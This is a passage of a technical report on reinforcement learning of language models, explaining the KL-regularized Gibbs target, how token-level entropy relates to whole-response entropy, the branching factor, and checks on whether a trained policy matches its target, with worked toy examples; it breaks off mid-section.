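# Sequence-level targets and token-level entropy in reinforcement learning of language models

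## The distribution that training aims at and the entropy that training logs

Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The model answers the same prompt several times, each answer earns a score, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This often makes the model much more accurate on mathematics and programming problems. But the model may also end up giving nearly the same answer every time, which makes it less useful to sample several answers and keep the best. Engineers watch for this by plotting entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The theory of this training also implies how varied the trained model's answers should be, but it describes the distribution over whole answers, while the plotted entropy measures the spread at single steps within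 an answer.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far (together, the prefix). A sampler draws one token and appends it, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer prefix. The process stops at a special end token or at a length limit. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

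π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, n is the response's length in tokens, and π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The meaning of "policy" varies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, uses the word for the next-token distribution. Other authors use it for the distribution over complete responses, as this report does here. The next-token distributions together determine the probability of every response through the product above.

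### The objective and its optimum

A reward r(y) assigns a number to each response y. The simplest training aim is to maximize average reward, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why this is a poor aim for a language model. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy produces only that response. If several tie for the highest, any division of probability among them is equally good. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not change this, because average reward contains no term for variety.

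The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance moved:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all responses to one prompt. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its two arguments are not interchangeable, because the average is over responses from the first. With the penalty, the objective for a prompt becomes

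J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL coefficient β determines how much extra reward a given departure from the reference must bring. Exactly one policy maximizes J, the Gibbs target, whose name comes from a distribution of the same form in statistical physics:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To build it, take the reference probability of each whole response, multiply by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof that nothing does better is short. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

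r(y) = β log [π⋆(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Put this in place of the reward in J. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the optimum, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the result in this exact form, for any policy at a finite divergence from the reference. The target is defined over complete responses, though it can also be written token by token.

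Korbak and colleagues had already described the objective as proportional to this divergence and read the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the Gibbs target is the posterior. On their reading, training with a KL penalty is an approximate way to compute a posterior, and it can fail either because the target is bad or because training doesn't approximate a good target well. They also point out that a neural network may be unable to represent the target exactly. A model's outputs could therefore lack variety because the target is narrow or because the model approximates a broad target poorly.

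For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are correct solutions by different methods and C is wrong, and the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct response by exp(10), about 22,000, before normalization. The target probabilities are then about 0.80 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.0001 for C. A remains four times as likely as B at every β, because both earn the same reward and so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor.

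Now take a policy that always produces A. It is right every time, and its divergence from the target is log(1/0.80), or 0.22, so it falls short of the best attainable J by only 0.022. The untrained reference falls short by 0.61. Method B has disappeared entirely, at a cost of less than three per cent of the optimum, which is 0.86. A policy can thus come very close to the best value of the objective while losing a correct method that the target retains. The order of arguments in the divergence explains why this is so cheap: the average is over what the policy produces, and the policy never produces B. In the other order, KL(π⋆ ‖ π), the divergence would be infinite. Huang and colleagues use both orders for this reason, one to find responses that a policy neglects and one to find responses that it overproduces. (The labels "forward" and "reverse" are an unreliable guide. *GIST* calls KL(π ‖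 π⋆) reverse, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(π ‖ π₀) forward, though in both the trained policy comes first.)

### Rewards from a checking program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, which is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs code against tests. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, credit the method to Lambert and colleagues in 2024 and count OpenAI's o1 model among its first large-scale uses. In mathematics the program usually checks only the answer, so all derivations that reach the correct answer earn the same reward, including faulty ones.

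Many of these runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so that rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become 1, −1, 1, −1. It applies each response's normalized reward to every token in that response, which makes the response more likely if the value is positive and less likely if it is negative. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing responses within a group removes the need for a second network to estimate how good a response is, but requires more samples per prompt.

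The Gibbs formula fits a GRPO run only loosely. When a quarter of a group's responses are correct, dividing by the standard deviation widens the reward gap between a right and a wrong response from 1 to about 2.3, so the same β has less than half as much weight relative to that gap. In the iterative version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round, which changes the target. A further complication, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns about, is that differentiating a log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens does not in general give the gradient of the KL divergence.

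The coefficient varies from run to run. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with 64 responses per question and rewards from a trained model instead of a checking program. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set it to zero by default. At zero, the Gibbs target is undefined. Under a pass-or-fail reward, every policy that is always right is then optimal, however varied or repetitive its responses, so the run has no single target distribution to reach.

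Besides average accuracy, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score averages this over prompts. If p = 0.05, pass@64 is about 96 per cent. *DeepSeekMath* contains an early comparison on two sets of mathematics problems, in which reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but left pass@k unchanged. The researchers inferred that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding to the model's fundamental abilities.

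For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on p, although it is sometimes taken as a measure of diversity. In the example with methods A and B, the target and the policy that always produces A have practically the same pass@k at every k. When pass@k is averaged over several prompts, it also depends on how p varies between them. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another scores 50 per cent at every k, while a model that solves each half the time scores 50 per cent at k = 1 and approaches 100 per cent as k grows.

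### Entropy over responses, tokens and answers

The Shannon entropy of a distribution is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero. When all outcomes are equally likely, e raised to the entropy equals the number of outcomes, which is two for a fair coin and six for a fair die.

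Applying that formula to the distribution over whole responses to a prompt gives the sequence entropy:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Token entropy is the same formula applied to the next-token distribution after a given prefix, with the sum running over the vocabulary. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) distinguishes it from surprisal, which is −log of the probability of the one token that the sampler drew. Mean token entropy averages token entropy over the positions of sampled responses. Answer entropy is the entropy of the distribution over final answers, where each answer's probability is the total probability of all responses that end in it, whatever their reasoning.

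One of these quantities can rise while another falls. The table uses the same three responses as before. A and B end in the same correct answer, and entropies are in nats.

| Policy | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Sequence entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
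| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the target raises the sequence entropy above that of the reference with the larger β and lowers it with the smaller β. A rise or fall is therefore not a fault in itself, and only a comparison with the target's entropy would show whether it is one. At β = 0.1, answer entropy almost vanishes even though two methods remain. Mean token entropy depends not only on the response probabilities but also on how the responses divide into tokens and how long they are.

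### What "policy entropy" means in a training log

Most RLVR papers report a quantity called "policy entropy". Cui and colleagues define it as the average token-level entropy on the training data and compute it for each batch of prompts. A year later, Xu and colleagues do the same, averaging the entropy of each next-token distribution over the positions of a response, then over responses and prompts. In the vocabulary above, this is mean token entropy. It is also the quantity that falls towards zero early in training in reports of entropy collapse.

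Papers use "policy entropy" for different quantities. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* uses it for the token entropy at a single position. In *AEM*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who train agents that act over many turns, use it for a sum over an entire run. They also prove that the sum of token entropies along a response, averaged over responses, equals the sequence entropy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) follows the definition of Cui and colleagues but reports that average token entropy is widely known as "sequence-level mean entropy", which a reader could easily mistake for the entropy of the sequence. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) note that authors often use "policy entropy" both for sequence entropy and for the length-normalized average that training systems report.

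People prefer the average token entropy largely because it is convenient. The model already computes a full next-token distribution at every position, so finding the entropy there takes almost no extra computation. Computing sequence entropy exactly would require summing over more possible responses than anyone could list. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, computes the entropy at each position with one line of code, then takes a mean over the batch. A mean over all positions in a batch gives long responses more weight than averaging within each response first and then across responses. If a 10-token response averages 1.0 nats and a 90-token response 0.1, the first method yields 0.19 and the second 0.55.

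The same guide calls entropy the most useful diagnostic in reinforcement learning, and describes a model with low next-token entropy as one that "will generate nearly the same thing every time". This draws a conclusion about whole responses from a measurement of single steps. By contrast, Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists token entropy and the diversity of complete responses separately, and warns that the various entropies in the field are mathematically related but not interchangeable. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) raises a different objection, that the usual entropy can rise because a model spreads probability over invalid outputs, which does not help the search for correct ones.

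The Gibbs target assigns a probability to every whole response. The entropy curve in the training log is an average over individual token steps, and its formula does not include the reference policy, the reward or β, which together define the target. How much can one infer from that curve about whether a model has reached its target, or about how varied its responses still are?

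## Adding token entropies up to the entropy of a whole response

Adding up the token entropies behind that curve along each response, then averaging the sums over the policy's own responses, gives the entropy of whole responses, or sequence entropy. Zhao and colleagues proved this identity for agents in *AEM*. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *GIST*, prove it in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* for any model that writes one token at a time, with responses of any length.

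### Why the sum is exact

A toy policy can solve a problem by method A or method B, and the first token of its response determines which, with equal probability. Each of the next 20 tokens is one of two equally likely synonyms, and the response then stops at a length limit. The policy has 2²¹ possible responses, about 2.1 million, all equally likely, so its sequence entropy is 21 × log 2, or 14.56 nats. Each token entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats, and the 21 token entropies also add up to 14.56 nats.

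The general proof starts from the product that gives a response its probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of surprisals:

−log π(y) = Σ −log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Averaged over responses, the left side is the sequence entropy by definition. On the right, fix a prefix and average the next token's surprisal over every token the policy might draw there. The result is the token entropy after that prefix, again by definition. Replacing each surprisal with the token entropy at its position therefore leaves the average unchanged:

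H(π) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of Σ h(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where h is the token entropy after a prefix. Varying lengths cause no difficulty. A finished response adds nothing at later positions, and the prefix already shows whether the response has finished. The decision to stop does count as a token, so the sum must include the entropy at the position where the end token appears.

Huang and colleagues assume that the sequence entropy is finite, but it can be infinite even for a model that always stops. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes only the letter a, repeated t times with probability 1/log₂(t+1) − 1/log₂(t+2). Long strings are so common under this rule that the entropy is infinite. A length limit keeps the entropy finite, because a sequence of known length ℓ over K symbols has an entropy of at most ℓ log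 K. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) use this standard bound for text in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*.

The identity also requires that the prefixes come from the policy itself. In an uneven version of the toy policy, method B has a single wording, a fixed text of 200 tokens, while method A keeps its 20 choices of synonym. The token entropies now add up to 14.56 nats for half the responses and 0.69 for the other half, so the sequence entropy is their average, 7.62. If all the prefixes came from responses that use method A, the same calculation would give 14.56, nearly twice the true value.

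### What the logged average leaves out

The entropy recorded in training logs is the total entropy divided by the number of tokens. For the original toy policy, this average is 0.693 nats. The table shows how changing the policy affects the total and the average.

| Toy policy | Methods | Tokens | Sum (nats) | Mean (nats) | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 21 | 14.56 | 0.693 | |
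| Method B gone | 1 | 21 | 13.86 | 0.660 | −4.8% |
| Choice of synonyms gone | 2 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.033 | −95% |
| Method B gone, 40 tokens of wording | 1 | 41 | 27.73 | 0.676 | −2.4% |
| 20 fixed tokens added at the end | 2 | 41 | 14.56 | 0.355 | −49% |

The policy's mean token entropy barely changes when it loses half of its methods, but falls enough to look like a collapse when it loses only synonyms. Using the sum instead doesn't solve the problem, because in the fourth row the sum almost doubles even though a method has disappeared. In the last row, adding a standard closing formula halves the mean, although the policy has the same number of responses as before, with the same probabilities. Both mean token entropy and length changed in some of the trained models discussed below.

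*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for holding entropy at a chosen level, proves the summation identity for padded responses of fixed length. It monitors mean token entropy, however, because the mean is less sensitive to length, and states that this mean does not in general equal the entropy of the response when lengths vary. In its GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the mean was 0.118 nats in the fourth pass through the training data. At that average, the token entropies of a 1,000-token response add up to 118 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 10⁵¹ responses. A model can therefore have a mean token entropy close to zero and still almost never write the same text twice.

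The sum can be recovered from some logs. If the program averages over all tokens in a batch, multiplying that mean by the average response length gives the average total per response. If it averages within each response first, the same multiplication gives the wrong total whenever long and short responses differ in mean token entropy. In the uneven toy policy, the responses average 111 tokens. The mean over all tokens is 0.069 nats, and multiplying it by 111 gives the correct total of 7.62. Averaging within responses first gives 0.348 nats, and the product is 38.7, which is five times too high.

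Averaging over prompts also hides how entropy is distributed among them. Suppose the original toy policy keeps all its choices on one prompt and always writes the same response to another. The average entropy over the two prompts is 0.347 nats. A policy that had lost half its choices on each prompt would have the same average, but it would still vary its responses to both.

Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or with top-p truncation, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. The identity also holds for the altered policy, but only if the sampling and the token entropies both use the altered probabilities. Suppose the uneven toy policy chooses method B 5 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.6 reduces that to 0.7 per cent, and top-p at 0.9 removes B. The full policy has a sequence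 entropy of 13.37 nats, and the truncated policy has 13.86. Combining prefixes from the truncated sampler with token entropies from the full model would give 14.06 nats, which is the entropy of neither policy.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, describes a remedy for a related mismatch. The developers record which tokens the truncation removed during sampling and apply the same mask to the model during training. Token entropies computed under that mask describe the truncated policy, which may lack a rare method that the full model can still produce. The developers also make several updates from each large batch of samples, so after the first update the responses come from a slightly older policy than the one in training.

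### Two ways for the curve to move

Mean token entropy can fall because the model has become more certain after the same prefixes, or because it now produces different prefixes, after which it was already certain. If training reduces the probability of method A from 0.5 to 0.1 in the uneven toy policy and changes nothing else, the average within responses drops from 0.348 to 0.069 nats, although the entropy of each synonym choice after A is unchanged.

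Computing the new model's token entropies on the old responses separates the two causes. Here the result is 0.339, so the change in next-token distributions accounts for only 0.01 of the fall. The other 0.27 comes from the model using method B, which has fixed text, more often.

The gradient of the sequence entropy has one term for each cause. Write S(y) for the total token entropy along a response, so that H is the sum of π(y) S(y) over all responses. The product rule, with the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

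∇H = average of ∇S(y) + average of S(y) · ∇log π(y)

where both averages are over the policy's own responses. In the first term the responses stay fixed and the next-token distributions along them change. The second makes responses with a high total more likely, just as a policy-gradient algorithm would if S(y) were the reward. A token cannot affect the entropies at its own position or earlier, so these drop out on average, and the second term weights each token by the entropies that come after it.

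In the uneven toy policy, let p be the probability of method A. The sequence entropy is the entropy of the first choice plus 20p log 2. At p = 0.5, the first choice and every choice of synonym have maximum entropy, so the first term of the gradient is zero. The second term is 20 log 2, or 13.86 nats per unit of p. Raising p to 0.6 would increase the sequence entropy from 7.62 to 8.99 nats.

### What an entropy bonus optimizes

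Developers often add a bonus to the training objective to stop entropy from collapsing. Wang and colleagues describe one equal to a coefficient times mean token entropy, averaged first within each response. If the program treats the sampled tokens as fixed and differentiates the entropy at each position, the bonus's gradient includes only the first term, divided by the response's length. On the uneven toy policy at p = 0.5, a bonus computed this way has no effect.

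Wang and colleagues derive both terms but drop the second from their analysis. They argue that changes in the local distributions matter most for preventing collapse, and that dropping the second term isolates the effect of sampling temperature on those distributions. In the uneven toy policy, the dropped term accounts for the entire gradient.

Restoring the missing part of the bonus would not necessarily protect variety of method, because an exact bonus on sequence entropy favours whichever method can be written in the most ways. The uneven policy's sequence entropy is greatest when all its responses are equally likely. Method A has 2²⁰ wordings and method B has one, so at that maximum the policy chooses B about once in a million responses. The incomplete bonus instead pulls the first choice, between A and B, towards even odds.

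Huang and colleagues lower entropy rather than raise it, to adapt a model to each new input. They found earlier methods that used each of the gradient's two terms without the other. One group of methods differentiates token entropies along a fixed output, which follows the first term. Another method treats the summed token entropy as a cost in reinforcement learning, which follows the second. A third version uses the surprisal of the whole response, −log π(y), as the cost, and this gives the full gradient. The first term vanishes when −log π(y) replaces S(y), because the probabilities always add up to one and so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. Using both terms, Huang and colleagues improved the speech recognizer Whisper across more than 20 domains, including noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents.

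The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is likewise the expected sum of their token-level divergences, which matters for whether training with a KL penalty can reach the Gibbs target. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses this sum to estimate the divergence with less sampling noise, by computing it exactly at each position instead of relying on the one sampled token. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating the penalty token by token gives at best part of the gradient, because it ignores each token's effect on later prefixes. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the full gradient weights a token by the log-ratios at its own and all later positions, while the token-level version uses only the log-ratio at the token's own position. According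 to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), an estimate of the divergence inside the loss supplies one part of the gradient, and the same estimate subtracted from the reward supplies the other.

Tang and Munos also tested how the target changes when a policy starts at the reference and follows different versions of the gradient, using a small problem with no sequence structure. The correct version reduced the divergence from the Gibbs target to a level that depended on the number of samples. Differentiating the KL estimate that GRPO uses led to a different distribution, in which each response has probability β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.1, this formula gives the wrong response a probability of 7 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent in the Gibbs target. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects its KL estimate by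 multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. This correction applies to each token separately, so it still omits the effect on later prefixes.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, turn average token entropy into a count. Their branching factor is e raised to the sequence entropy divided by length:

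B = exp(H(π) / N)

The branching factor is the number of equally likely options per token that would produce the same entropy. The original toy policy has a branching factor of exactly 2, which falls to 1.94 without method B and to 1.03 without the synonyms. For real models, Yang and colleagues sample 50 responses per prompt, usually at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and use the truncated distributions throughout. They divide each response's total entropy by its length before averaging, so in practice the branching factor is the exponential of mean token entropy.

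Computing a token entropy means summing over the vocabulary. For long responses, Yang and colleagues approximate the average token entropy by the response's surprisal divided by its length, which takes less computation because it needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that this approximation improves as responses get longer. Given the prefix, the difference between the sampled token's surprisal and the token entropy is zero on average, so the differences at separate positions are uncorrelated. If token probabilities have a lower limit above zero, the variance of the sum of these differences grows no faster than the length N, so the variance of their average shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The proof doesn't assume that the statistics of the text stay constant throughout. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct,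 Yang and colleagues found that the noise in the estimate became acceptably small within about 20 tokens.

The theorem relates a response's average surprisal to its own average token entropy, but these values can differ between responses. In the uneven toy policy, the average surprisal is 0.693 nats for a response by method A and 0.003 for one by method B, each exactly equal to that response's average token entropy. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) infers, partly from experiments, that long responses of the same length tend to have similar log-probabilities. That requires different responses to pass through similar amounts of token entropy as well. If method B's fixed text had 20 tokens, the two kinds of response would be equally long, but their total surprisals would still differ by 13.86 nats. Small samples also tend to miss rare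 responses with high entropy. Yang and colleagues' entropy estimate rose as they increased the sample from 4 responses to 64, and they advise reading the absolute values as lower bounds.

The main comparison is between base models, which have only been pretrained, and aligned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. At the start of a response, the branching factor was about 12 for base models and could be as low as 1.2 for aligned ones, equivalent to entropies of 2.5 and 0.2 nats. Over whole responses, aligned models had a branching factor two to five times lower. On a story-writing task, the branching factor for one published series of models started at 4.05. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, reduced it to 2.35. Reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm then reduced it only to 2.17, as did direct preference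 optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Most of the narrowing in that series thus came before reinforcement learning. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, however, DPO reduced the factor more than supervised fine-tuning did, by 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent.

The branching factor also usually declines over the course of a response, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues kept the model fixed and replaced its first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own text. In another experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but a small aligned model supplied a word wherever the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor quickly. Both experiments show that changing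 the prefix alone can substantially alter average token entropy.

### What the count includes

The sum includes all the randomness in a response: its method, mistakes, layout, wording and stopping point. The stopping point contributes only a small part. Santoso and colleagues separate the entropy of a text into the entropy of its length and the entropy of its content given that length, and with a limit of 8,192 tokens, length can contribute at most 9 nats. The limit for wording is much higher. In the original toy policy, method accounts for 0.69 of the 14.56 nats and synonyms for the other 13.86. Some studies similarly divide real models' entropy by outcome and solution strategy.

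In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues almost identically, so its branching factor at that step is 2. A model that picks one token 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise starts a completely different text, has a branching factor of about 1.06. The second model gets the lower score even though its alternative is more interesting. Yang and colleagues also compared the branching factor with Distinct-N, which measures how many different word sequences appear in a set of samples. The correlation was positive for some models and tasks, negative for others and absent elsewhere.

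The factor also does not show where in a response the choices lie. It is 2 for two tokens with two equally likely options each, and also for a choice among four equally likely options followed by a forced token. The factor also depends on how text is divided into tokens. If a new vocabulary merged the toy policy's synonyms into pairs, the policy's responses and their probabilities would stay the same, but the 14.56 nats would be spread over 11 tokens and the factor would rise from 2 to 3.8. (Yang and colleagues expect longer tokens to give a smaller factor, but for a fixed sequence entropy their own formula gives a larger one.) Raw values are therefore comparable only between models that share a vocabulary.

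Even then, models with equal branching factors can behave very differently. On multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of how much accuracy varies between repeated samples. Yet two reasoning models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both had a factor of 1.23, and the standard deviation of their single-sample accuracy was 27.1 points for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger.

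## What the Gibbs target looks like token by token

Entropy often falls as a training run approaches its Gibbs target, because the target gives wrong responses less probability than the reference policy does. Converting the target's probabilities for whole responses into next-token probabilities shows how far entropy should fall, and at which tokens.

### Soft values

Let Z(s) be the expected value of exp(r/β) when the reference policy completes the response from prefix s. Z(s) equals the Z in the Gibbs formula when s is the prompt alone, and exp(r(y)/β) when s is a finished response y.

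The target's probability of writing s is the sum of its probabilities for all responses that begin with s. Each of these is the reference probability of reaching s, times the reference probability of the remaining tokens, times exp(r/β)/Z. The sum is therefore π₀(s) · Z(s)/Z, where π₀(s) is the reference probability of reaching s. The same expression holds for the longer prefix sa, in which token a follows s. Dividing the expression for sa by the one for s gives the target's next-token probability:

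π⋆(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Z(sa) / Z(s)

Huang and colleagues use this form in *GIST*. The target multiplies the reference probability of each token a by the ratio Z(sa)/Z(s), which compares the prospects of reward after the token with those before it. The resulting probabilities already sum to one, because Z(s) is the average of Z(sa) over the reference policy's choices of a.

The quantity β log Z(s) is called the soft value of the prefix. According to *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), it is close to the average reward when β is large and approaches the best attainable reward as β goes to zero. A token's log-probability under the target differs from its log-probability under the reference model by the change in soft value divided by β, an identity that *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes as standard. The soft value is higher for a chance of high reward than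 for a certain, middling reward with the same average. Suppose one token leads to a certain reward of 0.5 and another to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability, then at β = 0.1 the target gives the second a probability of 98.7 per cent.

Pass-or-fail rewards are simpler. If the reference policy succeeds from s with probability p(s), then

Z(s) = 1 + p(s) · (exp(1/β) − 1)

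and only the chance of success matters. A token that leaves this chance unchanged keeps its reference probability at every β. Where none of the possible tokens affects the chance of success, as with a choice between synonyms, the target leaves the whole next-token distribution as it was. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), which deals with the interfaces of AI agents, contains a matching result for complete outputs. If the reward depends only on which action a text expresses, the optimum keeps the reference distribution over the different texts for each action. A finding that training changed only a small share of tokens is thus what the target itself predicts, and needs no special explanation.

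The target also limits the total gain of a correct response. Multiplying the ratios along the response cancels every intermediate Z(s) and leaves exp(1/β)/Z. This is always less than 1/P, where P is the reference policy's chance of solving the problem from the prompt. If P is a quarter, the log-probability of a correct response rises by less than log 4, or 1.39 nats, regardless of its length. Individual tokens are also limited because a probability can't exceed one. If the reference policy chose a token 95 per cent of the time, its probability can rise by only about 5 per cent. Huang and colleagues point out that large gains are possible only at tokens with low reference probability.

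### A choice between two methods

In a new example, the reference policy attempts a problem by method A or method B with equal probability. Method A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and method B 30 per cent, so the reference policy solves the problem 60 per cent of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that a single later step, either right or wrong, decides whether the attempt succeeds.

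As β goes to zero, the ratio Z(sa)/Z(s) approaches p(sa)/p(s), the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it. This ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, for A and 0.5 for B, so the target probabilities are 75 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. At β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39 and Z is 6.75 after A and 2.92 after B, so the target probability of A is 70 per cent.

| Policy | A, right | A, wrong | B, right | B, wrong | Total on A | Entropy of method choice (nats) |
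|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.010 | 0.229 | 0.072 | 70% | 0.612 |
| Target, β → 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 0.562 |
| Overshoot | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 99% | 0.056 |

However small β is, the target never chooses A more than three times as often as B. It keeps using B because it also corrects the later step. When β is close to zero, B's remaining attempts all succeed, and the target chooses B less often only because B had fewer correct attempts to begin with. A policy that chooses A 99 per cent of the time has gone well past the target. On a chart of entropy, though, the target and this policy both appear as a fall from 0.693 nats, and the chart doesn't show that the fall should stop at 0.562.

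Averaging over tokens makes the difference harder to see. Suppose each response also contains 20 choices between two equally likely synonyms. Mean token entropy then falls by 4.0 per cent if the policy reaches the target at small β, and by 7.4 per cent if it overshoots. Most of the fall on the way to the target is also unrelated to method. The two decisions that matter lose 0.60 nats in total, 0.47 from eliminating wrong steps and 0.13 from the choice of method.

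The target can also raise entropy at a choice. If the reference policy had picked the better method only 10 per cent of the time, the target at small β would pick it 25 per cent of the time, and the entropy of the choice would rise from 0.325 to 0.562 nats.

### Two checks on whole responses

Under a pass-or-fail reward, the Gibbs target multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. The relative probabilities of correct responses therefore stay the same for any β.

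- Correct responses keep their relative probabilities. In the table, "A, right" is three times as likely as "B, right" under the reference policy and under both targets.
- No correct response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. Z is an average of exp(1/β), for successes, and 1, for failures, so it cannot exceed exp(1/β) and the factor is never below one.

Both checks use the log-probability of each correct response under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference policy. At the target, this difference is the same for all correct responses to a prompt and is never negative. In the example at small β, both correct responses gain 0.51 nats. Under the policy that overshoots, "A, right" gains 0.79 nats and "B, right" loses 2.71, so the policy fails both checks. The responses should come from the reference policy or an independent source, because samples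 from the trained model will seldom include responses it has made unlikely. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a program can list every correct solution and score them all.

A third comparison uses the KL divergence from the reference policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the target's divergence rises towards log(1/P) as β falls but never exceeds it. A policy whose divergence exceeds this limit therefore does not match the target for any β. In the example, the limit is 0.51 nats and the overshooting policy's divergence is 0.75 nats.

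Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because the untrained reference policy passes both with differences of zero. But a policy can fail without having lost any method. A response's log-probability depends on all its wording, so small shifts at a thousand tokens that don't affect the method can add up to several nats. Summing the probabilities of all correct responses that use the same method avoids some of this problem, and the target preserves the ratios between these totals too. The checks also assume that correct responses earn equal rewards. A bonus for brevity or for a preferred format would change their relative probabilities at the optimum.

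Both checks remain valid if the reference policy is replaced during training, as *DeepSeekMath* describes. Each replacement multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by another common factor, so a run that reached its target in every round would still pass both checks against the original model.

### Why the target itself can be narrow

A policy could pass both checks and still give nearly the same response every time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a perfectly successful run would produce. They compared two responses under the target, which removes Z:

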